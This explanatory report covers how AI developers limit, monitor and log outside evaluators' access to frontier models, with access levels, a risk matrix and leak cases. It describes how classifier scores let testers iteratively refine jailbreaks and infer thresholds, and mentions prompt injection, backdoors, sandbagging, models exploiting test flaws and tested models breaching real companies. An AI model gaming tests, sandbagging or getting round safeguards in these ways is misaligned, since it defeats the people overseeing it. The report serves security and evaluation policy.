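# Limiting, monitoring and logging the access of third-party AI evaluators

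## What is privileged evaluator access, and why is it granted?

Privileged evaluator access is permission from the company that builds an AI model (the developer) for an outside person or organization (the evaluator) to test the model in ways that ordinary customers cannot. The developer may share an unreleased version, switch off a filter during the test, or let the evaluator see the numbers inside the model as it runs. This access matters for closed models, which the public can use only through the developer's website or programming interface (API). Developers have little extra access to grant for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove their protections without permission.

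Developers also test their own models, and they usually see more of the system than any outsider does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, explained in a 2025 report why its members still bring in outside evaluators. An outside team can check whether the developer's tests support its conclusions, or study the same question with a different method. Sometimes it provides knowledge or staff that the developer lacks.

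### Who the evaluators are

Few private organisations can do this work. METR measures how far an AI system can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes all three. It is a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. A newer kind of evaluator, the embedded evaluator, works inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

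Governments have set up their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntary agreements with both institutes by 2025, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that US CAISI had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In 2026 the US government renamed its centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an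 eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press story published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

Government bodies can bring classified knowledge that a private evaluator would struggle to match. When Anthropic built a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear technology, its staff wrote hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the filter. The US National Nuclear Security Administration then checked that the filter's scores matched the correct labels. The agency needed only a list of prompts and results for that check, but other tests require much more.

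### The safeguards around a deployed model

A customer using a public chatbot meets several layers of safeguards, or measures meant to prevent misuse. The developer trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. The developer also adds classifiers, separate models that score inputs or outputs for harmful content. Anthropic compares one such classifier, its nuclear filter, to the spam filter in an email inbox. The system blocks or flags a message if its score reaches a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous messages but also more innocent ones.

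Other safeguards work more slowly. In a summary of its safeguards plan, Anthropic describes using more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers also monitor accounts and ban users who repeatedly trigger the filters. Anthropic says in the same summary that some users may get access to models without the classifiers' restrictions, so evaluators are not the only people for whom a developer may remove a safeguard.

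### Testing what a model can do, and testing what stops it

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' own procedures first assess whether a model has reached a level of ability they regard as dangerous, for instance in helping someone to make a biological weapon. If it has, the developers then assess whether its safeguards are good enough to keep people from using that ability.

Refusals prevent evaluators from accurately measuring what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 hard questions about dangerous viruses, and the model declines 96 and answers the other four correctly. Nobody can tell from a score of 4 whether the model could have answered the rest. If it could, a single good jailbreak would make all those answers available, and the developer needs far stronger protections than the score suggests.

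The remedy is a reduced-safeguard configuration, a version of the system with one or more safeguards switched off or loosened. To test abilities, evaluators often use a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts took a helpful-only model through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much it would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Organisations that tested OpenAI's models for cybersecurity and biosafety worked both with and without the safety measures. However, a helpful-only model is trained differently from the public version, so an evaluator still has to ask how closely their abilities match.

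Some tests look for a model's tendencies more than its abilities, and these need a different kind of access. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging (a model scoring lower than it could because it has detected a test) may learn little from the model's answers alone. OpenAI gave several organisations access to its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because signs of sandbagging or scheming may appear only there.

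In safeguard testing, the protections stay in place and a tester tries to get round them. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, involved much more access than an ordinary user has. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected layers of the safeguards so that testers could probe the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts so that repeated flagged messages would not lock testers out before they had finished.

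The work yielded more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. However, breaking one layer with the others switched off does not show that an attacker could break the full product, and OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had these tools. By the end of the rapid testing, an attack that worked across the whole moderation system required sophisticated methods, and developing it set off so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. This is OpenAI's account of its own safeguards, but it also reports UK AISI's view that they had become substantially stronger.

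Testers of classifiers may need the scores as well. If the threshold is 0.5, harmful messages scoring 0.45 and 0.03 both get through, and an ordinary user sees only that each was answered. Someone who can read the scores sees two different faults. The developer could catch the message at 0.45 by lowering the threshold a little, though this would also block some innocent messages. The message at 0.03 is of a kind that the classifier fails to recognise at all, and no sensible threshold will catch it. To tell these cases apart, the tester also needs to know the threshold or be able to infer it.

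Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks and focus their research. The company also supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then try it against progressively stronger defences. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single vulnerability. Access to classifier scores would also help criminals find gaps in the safeguards.

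### Three levels of access

For a long time nobody had a common way to state how much access a test involved. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate model access (what the evaluator can do with the model), model information (what the developer discloses about it) and the time allowed. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes the access of the levels below it.

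| Level | Model access | Model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, with chain of thought; helpful-only versions; classifiers on or off | Standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards, statements about the developer's own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Adds further training on the evaluator's data, the probabilities of output words, classifier responses | Adds settings for tools and outputs, a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
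| AL3, white-box | Adds the model's internal signals, direct testing of the classifiers | Adds filter thresholds, full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The biology panel with its helpful-only model had AL1-level model access. The classifier scores Anthropic gave the two government institutes are an example of AL2. At AL3, an evaluator could look for sandbagging in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) without relying on what it writes. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

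The access levels rank how far an evaluator can see into a system, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the access could do in the wrong hands. Even AL1, described as "black-box" and "minimal information", includes a model that refuses nothing, with the filters off, which is what a would-be attacker would most like to have.

The labels are not quite settled either. Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but put raw chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1. The original paper is also inconsistent about filter thresholds. Its table of disclosures lists them as substantial information, which corresponds to AL2, but its description of the levels includes them only at AL3. Because the label alone leaves much unclear, it is safer for a report to list what the evaluator received.

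Separating access, information and time is useful because a shortage of one can waste the others. An evaluator with only a week is unlikely to get through a thick file on the training data. One kind of access can also partly make up for another. A developer worried about sharing its documents might disclose fewer of them and allow deeper use of the model. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that such substitutions can make up for much. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outputs alone, however much the evaluator has read about the model.

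### Limits on the access

Deep access creates its own risks, including theft of the model and misuse of an unfiltered version. Developers limit these risks through ordinary security practices, and a contractor's door pass illustrates most of them. For example, when an electrician comes to rewire the third floor of an office, reception issues a pass. The pass is a credential, which proves the holder's identity to the system. It opens only the third floor and the switch room, following the rule of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Access is time-bound, because the pass stops working at six on Friday unless somebody renews it. If the electrician loses the pass on Wednesday, reception cancels it the same day, which is called revocation.

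A guard watches the corridor cameras and can walk over if something looks wrong. This is monitoring, which means watching activity as it happens, or soon after, so that someone can intervene. The door system also records the time and pass number of every opening. A lasting record of who did what, when and with which permission is called an audit trail. It may be useful months later, for example when someone notices that a cable is missing.

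Least privilege applies to software as much as to people. During a test, evaluators often let an AI model act through tools as an evaluation agent, with permissions they have given it. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for such work. The agencies ask operators to give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

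NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US catalogue of security and privacy controls, groups controls like these into families such as "access control" and "audit and accountability". The catalogue covers all types of information systems, so developers and evaluators have to work out what a control such as least privilege means for a helpful-only model.

Each of these limits can also weaken the test, because an evaluator may miss a fault that starts in a part of the system they can't access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage the risks of wider access with measures from other industries, and they call AL2 "clearly within reach". Hurel and colleagues are warier of at least one part of AL2. They place retraining a model on an evaluator's own data at that level, and they rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. The two groups may have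 different arrangements in mind, since a retrained copy that stays on the developer's servers is much less dangerous than one that leaves them. Neither report is based on a trial comparing the same evaluation under tighter and looser limits.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words can make testing much faster, but they can also reveal a developer's secrets. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to some question 2% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers must ask about 1,200 times to measure that rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read off the rate after asking once. But Charnock and colleagues note that the same probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. If the developer withholds them to protect that information, the evaluator must run about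 1,200 queries instead of one for every question in the test.

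## What can go wrong when outsiders hold this access?

A developer can probably tolerate an outsider working out the size of its model. More seriously, someone could copy the whole model, or steal an evaluator's password and plan a cyberattack using a version that refuses nothing. Hurel and colleagues published a RUSI taskforce's list of such dangers in May 2026.

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on what the risks are, which kinds of access create them, and how to reduce them. Across the workshops and individual consultations, Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies, so both people who grant access and people who want more of it contributed. Google, which supported the project, is itself a developer that decides which outsiders get access.

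The work covers only closed models, and only evaluation companies and independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators, law enforcement and, on a strict reading, UK AISI and US CAISI. This is a large gap, because those two institutes received some of the deepest access that developers have described. A government institute may guard its systems better than a small non-profit, but foreign intelligence services may try harder to break into it.

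### Hostile people, mistakes and the model itself

Hurel and colleagues describe three sources of harm. Suppose an evaluator has a key to a helpful-only model. A criminal might trick a member of staff into handing it over (adversarial exploitation). A researcher might publish code with the key left in it (unintentional compromise). Or the model, working as an evaluation agent, might find the key and use it for something nobody asked for (model misbehaviour).

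The taskforce concentrates on how hostile people and mistakes cause or worsen problems, and mostly sets aside what a model might do by itself. However, these three sources can combine. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported a case in which a configuration error left a route to the internet open and the models under test then attacked real companies.

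### The seven risks

Model theft means getting a working copy of the model. The most direct method is to copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but only an evaluator who can read the weights can leak or steal them. A slower method is distillation, in which a thief asks the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers until it behaves like the first. Every evaluator has the access this requires, because it takes only the ability to send prompts and keep the replies. Honest testing also produces many replies. A test of 1,000 questions, each asked 1,200 times, yields 1.2 million answers, although someone copying the model would rather ask 1.2 million different questions.

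In capability reconstruction, the thief takes the know-how needed to build a similar model. An evaluator might hold some of that know-how in a breakdown of the training data or a developer's internal test reports. Evaluators can also remember what they learn, and Charnock and colleagues point out that those who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for instance by training it on poisoned data or planting a backdoor. An evaluator could do this only with permission to retrain the model or edit its internals. The change persists for everyone who later uses the altered copy, so much of the danger depends on which copy the evaluator can change. If the developer deletes a retrained copy after the test, the change never reaches customers.

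Safety bypass means getting past a model's protections without changing the model. Evaluators who test safeguards may hold working jailbreaks, classifier scores and reports of unfixed faults, all of which would save an attacker time. Safety bypass also includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a document, and the model follows them. If an evaluation agent reads outside material, an attacker might use prompt injection to misuse the agent's permissions without stealing any credential.

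Accidental exposure is the release of sensitive material by mistake. For example, an evaluator might save a helpful-only model's answers about dangerous viruses in a cloud folder that anyone with the link can open.

The remaining two risks are credential compromise and access persistence, which Hurel and colleagues call cross-cutting because they make every other risk worse. In a credential compromise, someone gets an evaluator's key or password through a trick, a break-in or a dishonest insider, and may then use it to obtain wider permissions. In access persistence, an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it. A thief with a stolen key can do whatever its owner could, and an account that nobody closed gives the thief more time to do it. Credentials that expire on schedule help limit both risks.

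Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome of these risks. An attacker could weaponise a model by stealing it, bypassing its safeguards, or stealing an evaluator's key to a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also consider, as an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. They think outsiders are unlikely to leak a developer's secrets.

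Charnock and colleagues also mention a different sort of risk, that a developer's reputation may suffer if worrying behaviour by its model becomes public. This is a poor argument for tighter security, because the risk is to the company and the public may have good reason to want to know about the behaviour.

### How the taskforce rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues combine the risks and the types of access in a table they call the access–risk matrix. They list six types of access in their summary and seven in their main text, but the table has eight rows: queries, reading the model's internals, changing them, configuration, training data, evaluation data and results, the tools connected to the model, and the computers that run it. The eight columns are the seven risks and weaponisation. Of the 64 combinations, 47 have a rating and 17 are marked not applicable.

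A rating is high if the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps in a meaningful way but is not the main route, and low if it contributes only a little or indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
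|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | n/a | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | n/a | Medium | High | Medium | n/a |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | n/a | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | n/a | Low | Medium | High | Medium | n/a |

Queries get a high rating for safety bypass because people usually jailbreak a model by sending it prompts. They get a medium rating for theft because distillation is possible but less direct than reading the weights. The ability to change a model's internals has four high ratings, the three in the extract and another for weaponisation. No other type of access has more than two, which fits the taskforce's conclusion that the ability to change internals is the riskiest access to grant.

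Hurel and colleagues also conclude that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest risk overall. Their table gives this less support, because queries and evaluation results each have one high rating, while configuration (the standing instructions and settings that shape a model's behaviour) has none.

The taskforce calls these ratings "severity levels", but they measure how much a type of access contributes to an attack and reflect little of the damage that would follow. For example, accidental exposure is rated equally high for a model's internals and for evaluation results. But a leaked test report loses much of its value to attackers once the developer fixes the faults it describes, while leaked weights stay useful for as long as the model does. A developer deciding what to protect first would have to estimate the damage separately.

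The matrix also has no row for a helpful-only model, so it rates querying one the same as querying the public version, even though a thief with a key to the helpful-only model needs no jailbreak. The medium rating for weaponisation through queries may be fair for the public version, but by the taskforce's own definitions the rating for the helpful-only model should probably be high.

### What the ratings rest on

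The ratings are expert judgements, informed by published research and reported incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect others to revise them. They say the citations in the matrix show how strong the evidence is for each risk. Only 16 of the 47 rated combinations have a citation, so by that standard much of the evidence is weak. None of the 16 concerns credential compromise or access persistence, the two risks that are supposed to worsen all the others.

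The matrix is also slightly inconsistent about access persistence and credential compromise. Hurel and colleagues write that these two risks amplify threats across every type of access, yet they mark access persistence as not applicable to three of the eight types. They also mark credential compromise as not applicable to the tools connected to a model, although another of their tables lists login tokens under that heading. These look like slips in an early version of a framework. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are old problems in computer security, so there is reason to take them seriously even without a study of AI evaluators.

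It is harder to say how often any of this happens to evaluators. The taskforce illustrates each risk with a real case, but most of the cases involve other people:

| Risk | Case | Who had the access |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models | Users of OpenAI's API |
| Capability reconstruction | US charges that a former Google employee stole details of its AI computing systems | An employee |
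| Model manipulation | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built on an open model | Anyone |
| Safety bypass | EchoLeak, a flaw through which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data | Anyone able to send the email |
| Accidental exposure | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model | Approved outside researchers |
| Credential compromise | The theft of login tokens for Drift, a sales chatbot | A software supplier |
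| Access persistence | A folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public | A contractor |
| Weaponisation | A criminal's use of Anthropic's Claude Code in attacks on perhaps 17 or more organisations | A user of a coding tool |

Only the LLaMA case concerns outsiders to whom a developer had given a model for research or testing. Some of the other cases only loosely match the risk they illustrate. The maker of WormGPT did not need to break into anything, because the underlying model was free to download. The contractor's folder held guidance on which websites to use in training Anthropic's models, and there was no sign that anyone had misused it. That case involved a careless setting, not access that continued past its end date, so it would fit better under accidental exposure.

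Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are not necessarily about evaluators and that some of the threats remain hypothetical. They also note that no comprehensive system exists for reporting misuse or exploitation of AI models. The lack of evaluator cases is therefore weak evidence that evaluators are safe. Thefts could be rare, or the companies involved could have kept them quiet.

### The LLaMA leak

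In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers LLaMA, a language model it was developing. Relying on a letter that two US senators sent to Meta that June, Hurel and colleagues report that the company did not restrict access to the underlying model, software and data. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network open to anyone.

Hurel and colleagues class this leak as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend to publish the model. They attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. But whoever put the files on BitTorrent may well have done so on purpose, so the leak could be both a mistake by Meta and a deliberate act by someone else.

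Vetting recipients gives limited protection when each one gets a full copy of the model's weights. If 100 research teams each have an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one team does is about 63%. Once the weights are on a public network, the developer can no longer revoke access to them. An evaluator who tests a closed model through an API never receives the weights, but could still leak the API key.

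### The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so they could strengthen their defences. Later that month Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. A day later Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company did not confirm that the access had happened, and it had not detected any breach beyond the vendor's systems, so the details below come from Bloomberg's reporting, as other outlets relayed it.

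Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that members of a private Discord chat group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers had reached Mercor through a compromised open-source tool. Two security failures outside Anthropic had therefore helped the group before anyone used the contractor's login.

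The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks and used the model for simple jobs such as building websites. According to Tom's Hardware, it did this to avoid Anthropic's attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Bloomberg's source also claimed, according to The Decoder, that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

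None of these accounts describes the contractor as an evaluator, and CBS News describes Anthropic's vendors as companies that help develop its models. But an evaluator's staff also log in from outside with credentials issued by a developer, so the same thing could happen to them. If the reports are right, the contractor's login worked on a model it was never meant to reach, and the main obstacle was finding the model's address. Under least privilege, the system would have rejected that login even if the user knew the address.

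The number of people with access also affects the risk of a leak. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, and he thought thousands of their staff probably had it. A team of evaluators is far smaller, so a thief has fewer people to trick or bribe. But the team may have a helpful-only version of the model, which would give a thief more reason to target it.

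## How is access narrowed to what a test needs?

Whether a test needs a helpful-only model depends on the claim the evaluator wants to check. Many tests do not need one, and an evaluator who never receives the model cannot leak it. The developer and the evaluator can therefore start by writing down the claim and the evidence that would support or refute it. The developer then grants only the access that produces this evidence, and both sides agree on a named person who can approve exceptions.

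Some claims need very little access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's review of OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had studied whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous, and METR could assess the study's method from documents alone, without the model's weights or its own tests. Charnock and colleagues report another case, in which OpenAI only confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A leak of that statement would have revealed almost nothing, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

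OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do, claims about how well safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. Each kind needs a different test. The same reasoning gives different permissions for these five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Access that provides it | Access it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Answers to hard questions, without refusals | A helpful-only model and the tools a capable user would have | Classifier scores |
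| The classifier catches 98% of harmful biology requests | Block decisions on a random sample of requests | The classifier alone | Any model's answers |
| An expert cannot get past all the safeguards | Attacks on the complete product, with a record of the effort | The public version, with account bans off | Permission to change the model |
| The model is not sandbagging | The reasoning behind its answers | Chain of thought for the test questions | Classifier scores |
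| Model A is better at programming than model B | Results on the same tasks with the same tools and budget | Both models in their public form | Details of the safeguards |

An evaluator can reach a wrong result if its access leaves out evidence it needs. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model's success rate at first implied that it could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and OpenAI reports that removing them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR could not have made that correction from the final scores alone.

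### What a permission specifies

A permission should apply to one fixed version of the model. If the developer updates the model during the evaluation, the evaluator's early and late results describe different systems. Fixing the version also prevents a stolen access key from working on the next model. However, the developer may release a different version from the one the evaluator tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release, and Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check that the tested and released versions match.

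The developer should switch off only the safeguard that interferes with the test, and only for the type of harm being tested. This is easy if the developer has a separate classifier for each subject. When testing for biology risks, it can turn off the biology classifier and leave the cyberattack classifier running. A helpful-only model is harder to limit, since it will probably answer questions about cyberattacks as readily as questions about viruses, but the developer can still run its other classifiers alongside the model. Someone who stole the access key would then get help mostly with biology, which is still dangerous but a narrower risk.

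Most tests need read-only access. For tests that involve retraining a model, Hurel and colleagues recommend using a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the altered copy away from other systems.

Giving evaluators too few tools can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the software around it condensed the earlier parts of a long session, which helped the model keep the details it needed. An evaluator without such software would have underestimated the model. A sensible compromise is to allow a wide range of tools inside an isolated environment and strictly limit connections out of it.

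Limits on use can also cause a test to understate a model's ability. According to OpenAI, UK AISI raised a model's budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text in which developers measure use. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. If a developer's cap stops a test while results are still improving, the evaluator has found a lower bound on the model's ability and should report it as one.

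A permission should name individual testers as well as their organisation, and the developer should give each tester a separate credential. If two testers share a key, the developer cannot tell from its records which one sent a message, and it cannot lock one out without locking out the other.

### Dividing duties and building a narrow door

Charnock and colleagues recommend two controls for outside evaluators, least privilege and separation of duties, which NIST's catalogue of security controls lists as AC-6 and AC-5. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs. It applies to programs acting for people as well as to the people themselves, so an evaluation agent should have its own short list of permissions rather than all of its operator's. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, for example, the clerk who enters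 a large payment cannot also approve it.

The engineer who sets up the access should not be the person who approves it. The team that built a classifier should not decide alone what evaluators may see of it, because a bad result would reflect on that team's work. On the evaluator's side, one person could run the attacks while another judges whether the answers are dangerous. An organisation with three testers can split roles only so much, so the developer may have to do most of the splitting.

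Gomez and colleagues propose dividing auditors by the sensitivity of the material they see. Generalists would see policies through ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would see model weights and dangerous-capability results only in a "clean room" that has no outside network, blocks data export, and disables the clipboard and screen capture. The proposal is for a developer's internal auditors, but an outside evaluator could work in the same room.

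For API access, Hurel and colleagues recommend scoped endpoints. An endpoint is an address on the developer's servers that accepts requests from other programs. An ordinary customer's key may work with every model available to that account, while a scoped endpoint accepts only the requests a particular test requires. The server checks that the key belongs to a named tester, that the request is for the approved model version, and that the tester has queries left. It also applies the agreed safeguard settings itself, so the tester cannot change them by editing the request. These checks would probably have stopped the contractor's login in the reported Mythos case.

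Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control in their list. This is practical because the developer runs the servers, but the evaluator has to trust the developer when it says a safeguard is off. The evaluator can check by sending a few harmless messages that the classifier is known to block by mistake. If the system still blocks them, the settings are wrong.

### What a threshold reveals

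The classifier blocks a message when its score *s* is at least the threshold τ. A developer choosing τ has to weigh misses (harmful messages that get through) against false blocks (harmless messages that get blocked).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones a day. With invented but plausible error rates, the choice might look like this:

| τ | Miss rate | Harmful messages missed | False-block rate | Harmless messages blocked |
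|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 1 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 6 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch one more harmful message a day and block another 15,000 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed message could do. An evaluator who measures only the miss rate cannot judge the developer's choice of τ, because any classifier can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

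A tester learns little from block decisions alone. Suppose the blocking threshold τ is 0.5 and a tester rewords a blocked message three times, lowering its score from 0.92 to 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.53. The system blocks all four versions, so the tester needs the scores to see that the changes are helping and that one more might be enough. A program can automate this by keeping every change that lowers the score. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that refined a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, a single technique that works on many harmful requests.

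Charnock and colleagues place classifier responses at AL2 and thresholds at AL3, but withholding the threshold τ from a tester who sees both scores and decisions protects very little. If a message scoring 0.47 gets through and one scoring 0.52 does not, τ must lie between them. A tester who can find messages with suitable scores needs only about seven to locate τ to within 0.01. Without scores, knowing that τ is 0.5 does not tell an attacker which messages fall below it.

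Of these three disclosures, continuing access to scores would therefore help an attacker most. A leaked threshold is much less serious, and the developer can change it. A copy of the classifier would be worse than any of them, because an attacker could run it privately and search for weeks without triggering the flags that would get an ordinary account banned. Charnock and colleagues include classifier weights in their most comprehensive level of disclosure, but few evaluators should need a copy, since an endpoint can return the same scores while the developer counts the queries. The same paper also suggests letting evaluators view filters and thresholds in a controlled environment, with time limits and a record of what they did.

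### A ten-day test

Suppose a developer claims that its biological-misuse classifier misses about 2% of harmful requests and that an expert team could not find a universal jailbreak for it in ten working days. Four outside testers have ten days to check both claims.

To estimate the miss rate, they draw a random sample from a large collection of harmful requests and count how many get through. If the true rate is *p* and the sample has *n* requests, the margin of error *e* at 95% confidence is roughly

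*e* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), which gives *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

With *p* = 0.02 and *e* = 0.01, *n* is about 753. The testers should see around 15 misses, and could then say the rate is probably between 1% and 3%. Halving the margin would take four times as many requests, about 3,012. The calculation also assumes the developer's 2% is roughly right. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 753 has a margin of about 1.6 percentage points, and a one-point margin takes about 1,825 requests.

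The formula fails if nothing gets through, because it then gives a margin of zero. The testers can instead find the highest miss rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero misses in 3,000 requests therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. This test is hard to pass, because even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05% would let at least one request through about 78% of the time, and a single miss raises the upper bound to about 0.16%.

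Rate limits have to be high enough for these numbers. At fifty queries a day, the testers would have only 500 in ten days. Their margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points, and even if they found no misses, they could not show that the miss rate is below 0.6%. Charnock and colleagues say more generally that the limits on ordinary accounts may prevent statistically significant results.

The requests also have to be independent of each other and randomly chosen. Testing 753 rewordings of 20 questions gives much less information than testing 753 different questions. The result applies only to the collection of requests the testers drew from, so a classifier that does well on plain English requests might do badly on coded ones.

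### Why searching for an attack is different

This arithmetic assumes that testers ignore earlier results when choosing each request. Attackers instead study what nearly worked and try something similar. Suppose one random request in 3,000 gets through, a miss rate of 0.03%. If a tester works out why and can apply the same trick to every other request, an attacker who knows the trick will succeed almost every time.

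It is just as hard to estimate an attack success rate from a failed search. If the testers try 20,000 attacks and none works, they cannot use the 3/*n* rule to conclude that attacks succeed less than 0.015% of the time. They have shown only that they did not find a working attack with the methods and effort they used.

The budget for a search should therefore depend on which attacker the developer is worried about. OpenAI recommends testing the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. Its example is UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, in which expert testers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build software that reused a successful bypass from one request to the next. Their universal jailbreak worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had provided. If they had been allowed only to type prompts by hand, they might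 have reported a less serious problem.

The testers should also count the flags they set off, even if the developer has disabled account bans for them. If developing an attack sets off 2,000 flags and the system normally bans an account after 50, a real attacker would need about 40 accounts. That estimate is more useful to the developer than the number of failed attempts.

For the ten-day test, the testers might ask for 753 harmful requests and 753 harmless biology questions, which would measure a false-block rate of about 2% equally well. Another 494 queries for repeats and mistakes bring the total to 2,000. They use these in the first two days, then spend up to 2,500 a day on the search for the remaining eight, which is 20,000 more. The whole permission might look like this:

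| Part of the scope | Granted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One fixed version of the classifier and of the public model behind it | Later versions; the helpful-only model |
| Safeguards | Account bans off for the test accounts | Switching off anything else |
| Type of harm | Biological misuse | Chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse |
| Read or write | Reading scores, block decisions, the threshold and the public model's answers | Retraining, changing settings, copying the classifier |
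| Tools and network | An isolated computer that connects to one endpoint | The open internet; the developer's other systems |
| Queries | 2,000 for the samples and 20,000 for the search, at most 2,500 a day | Carrying unused queries over to another test |
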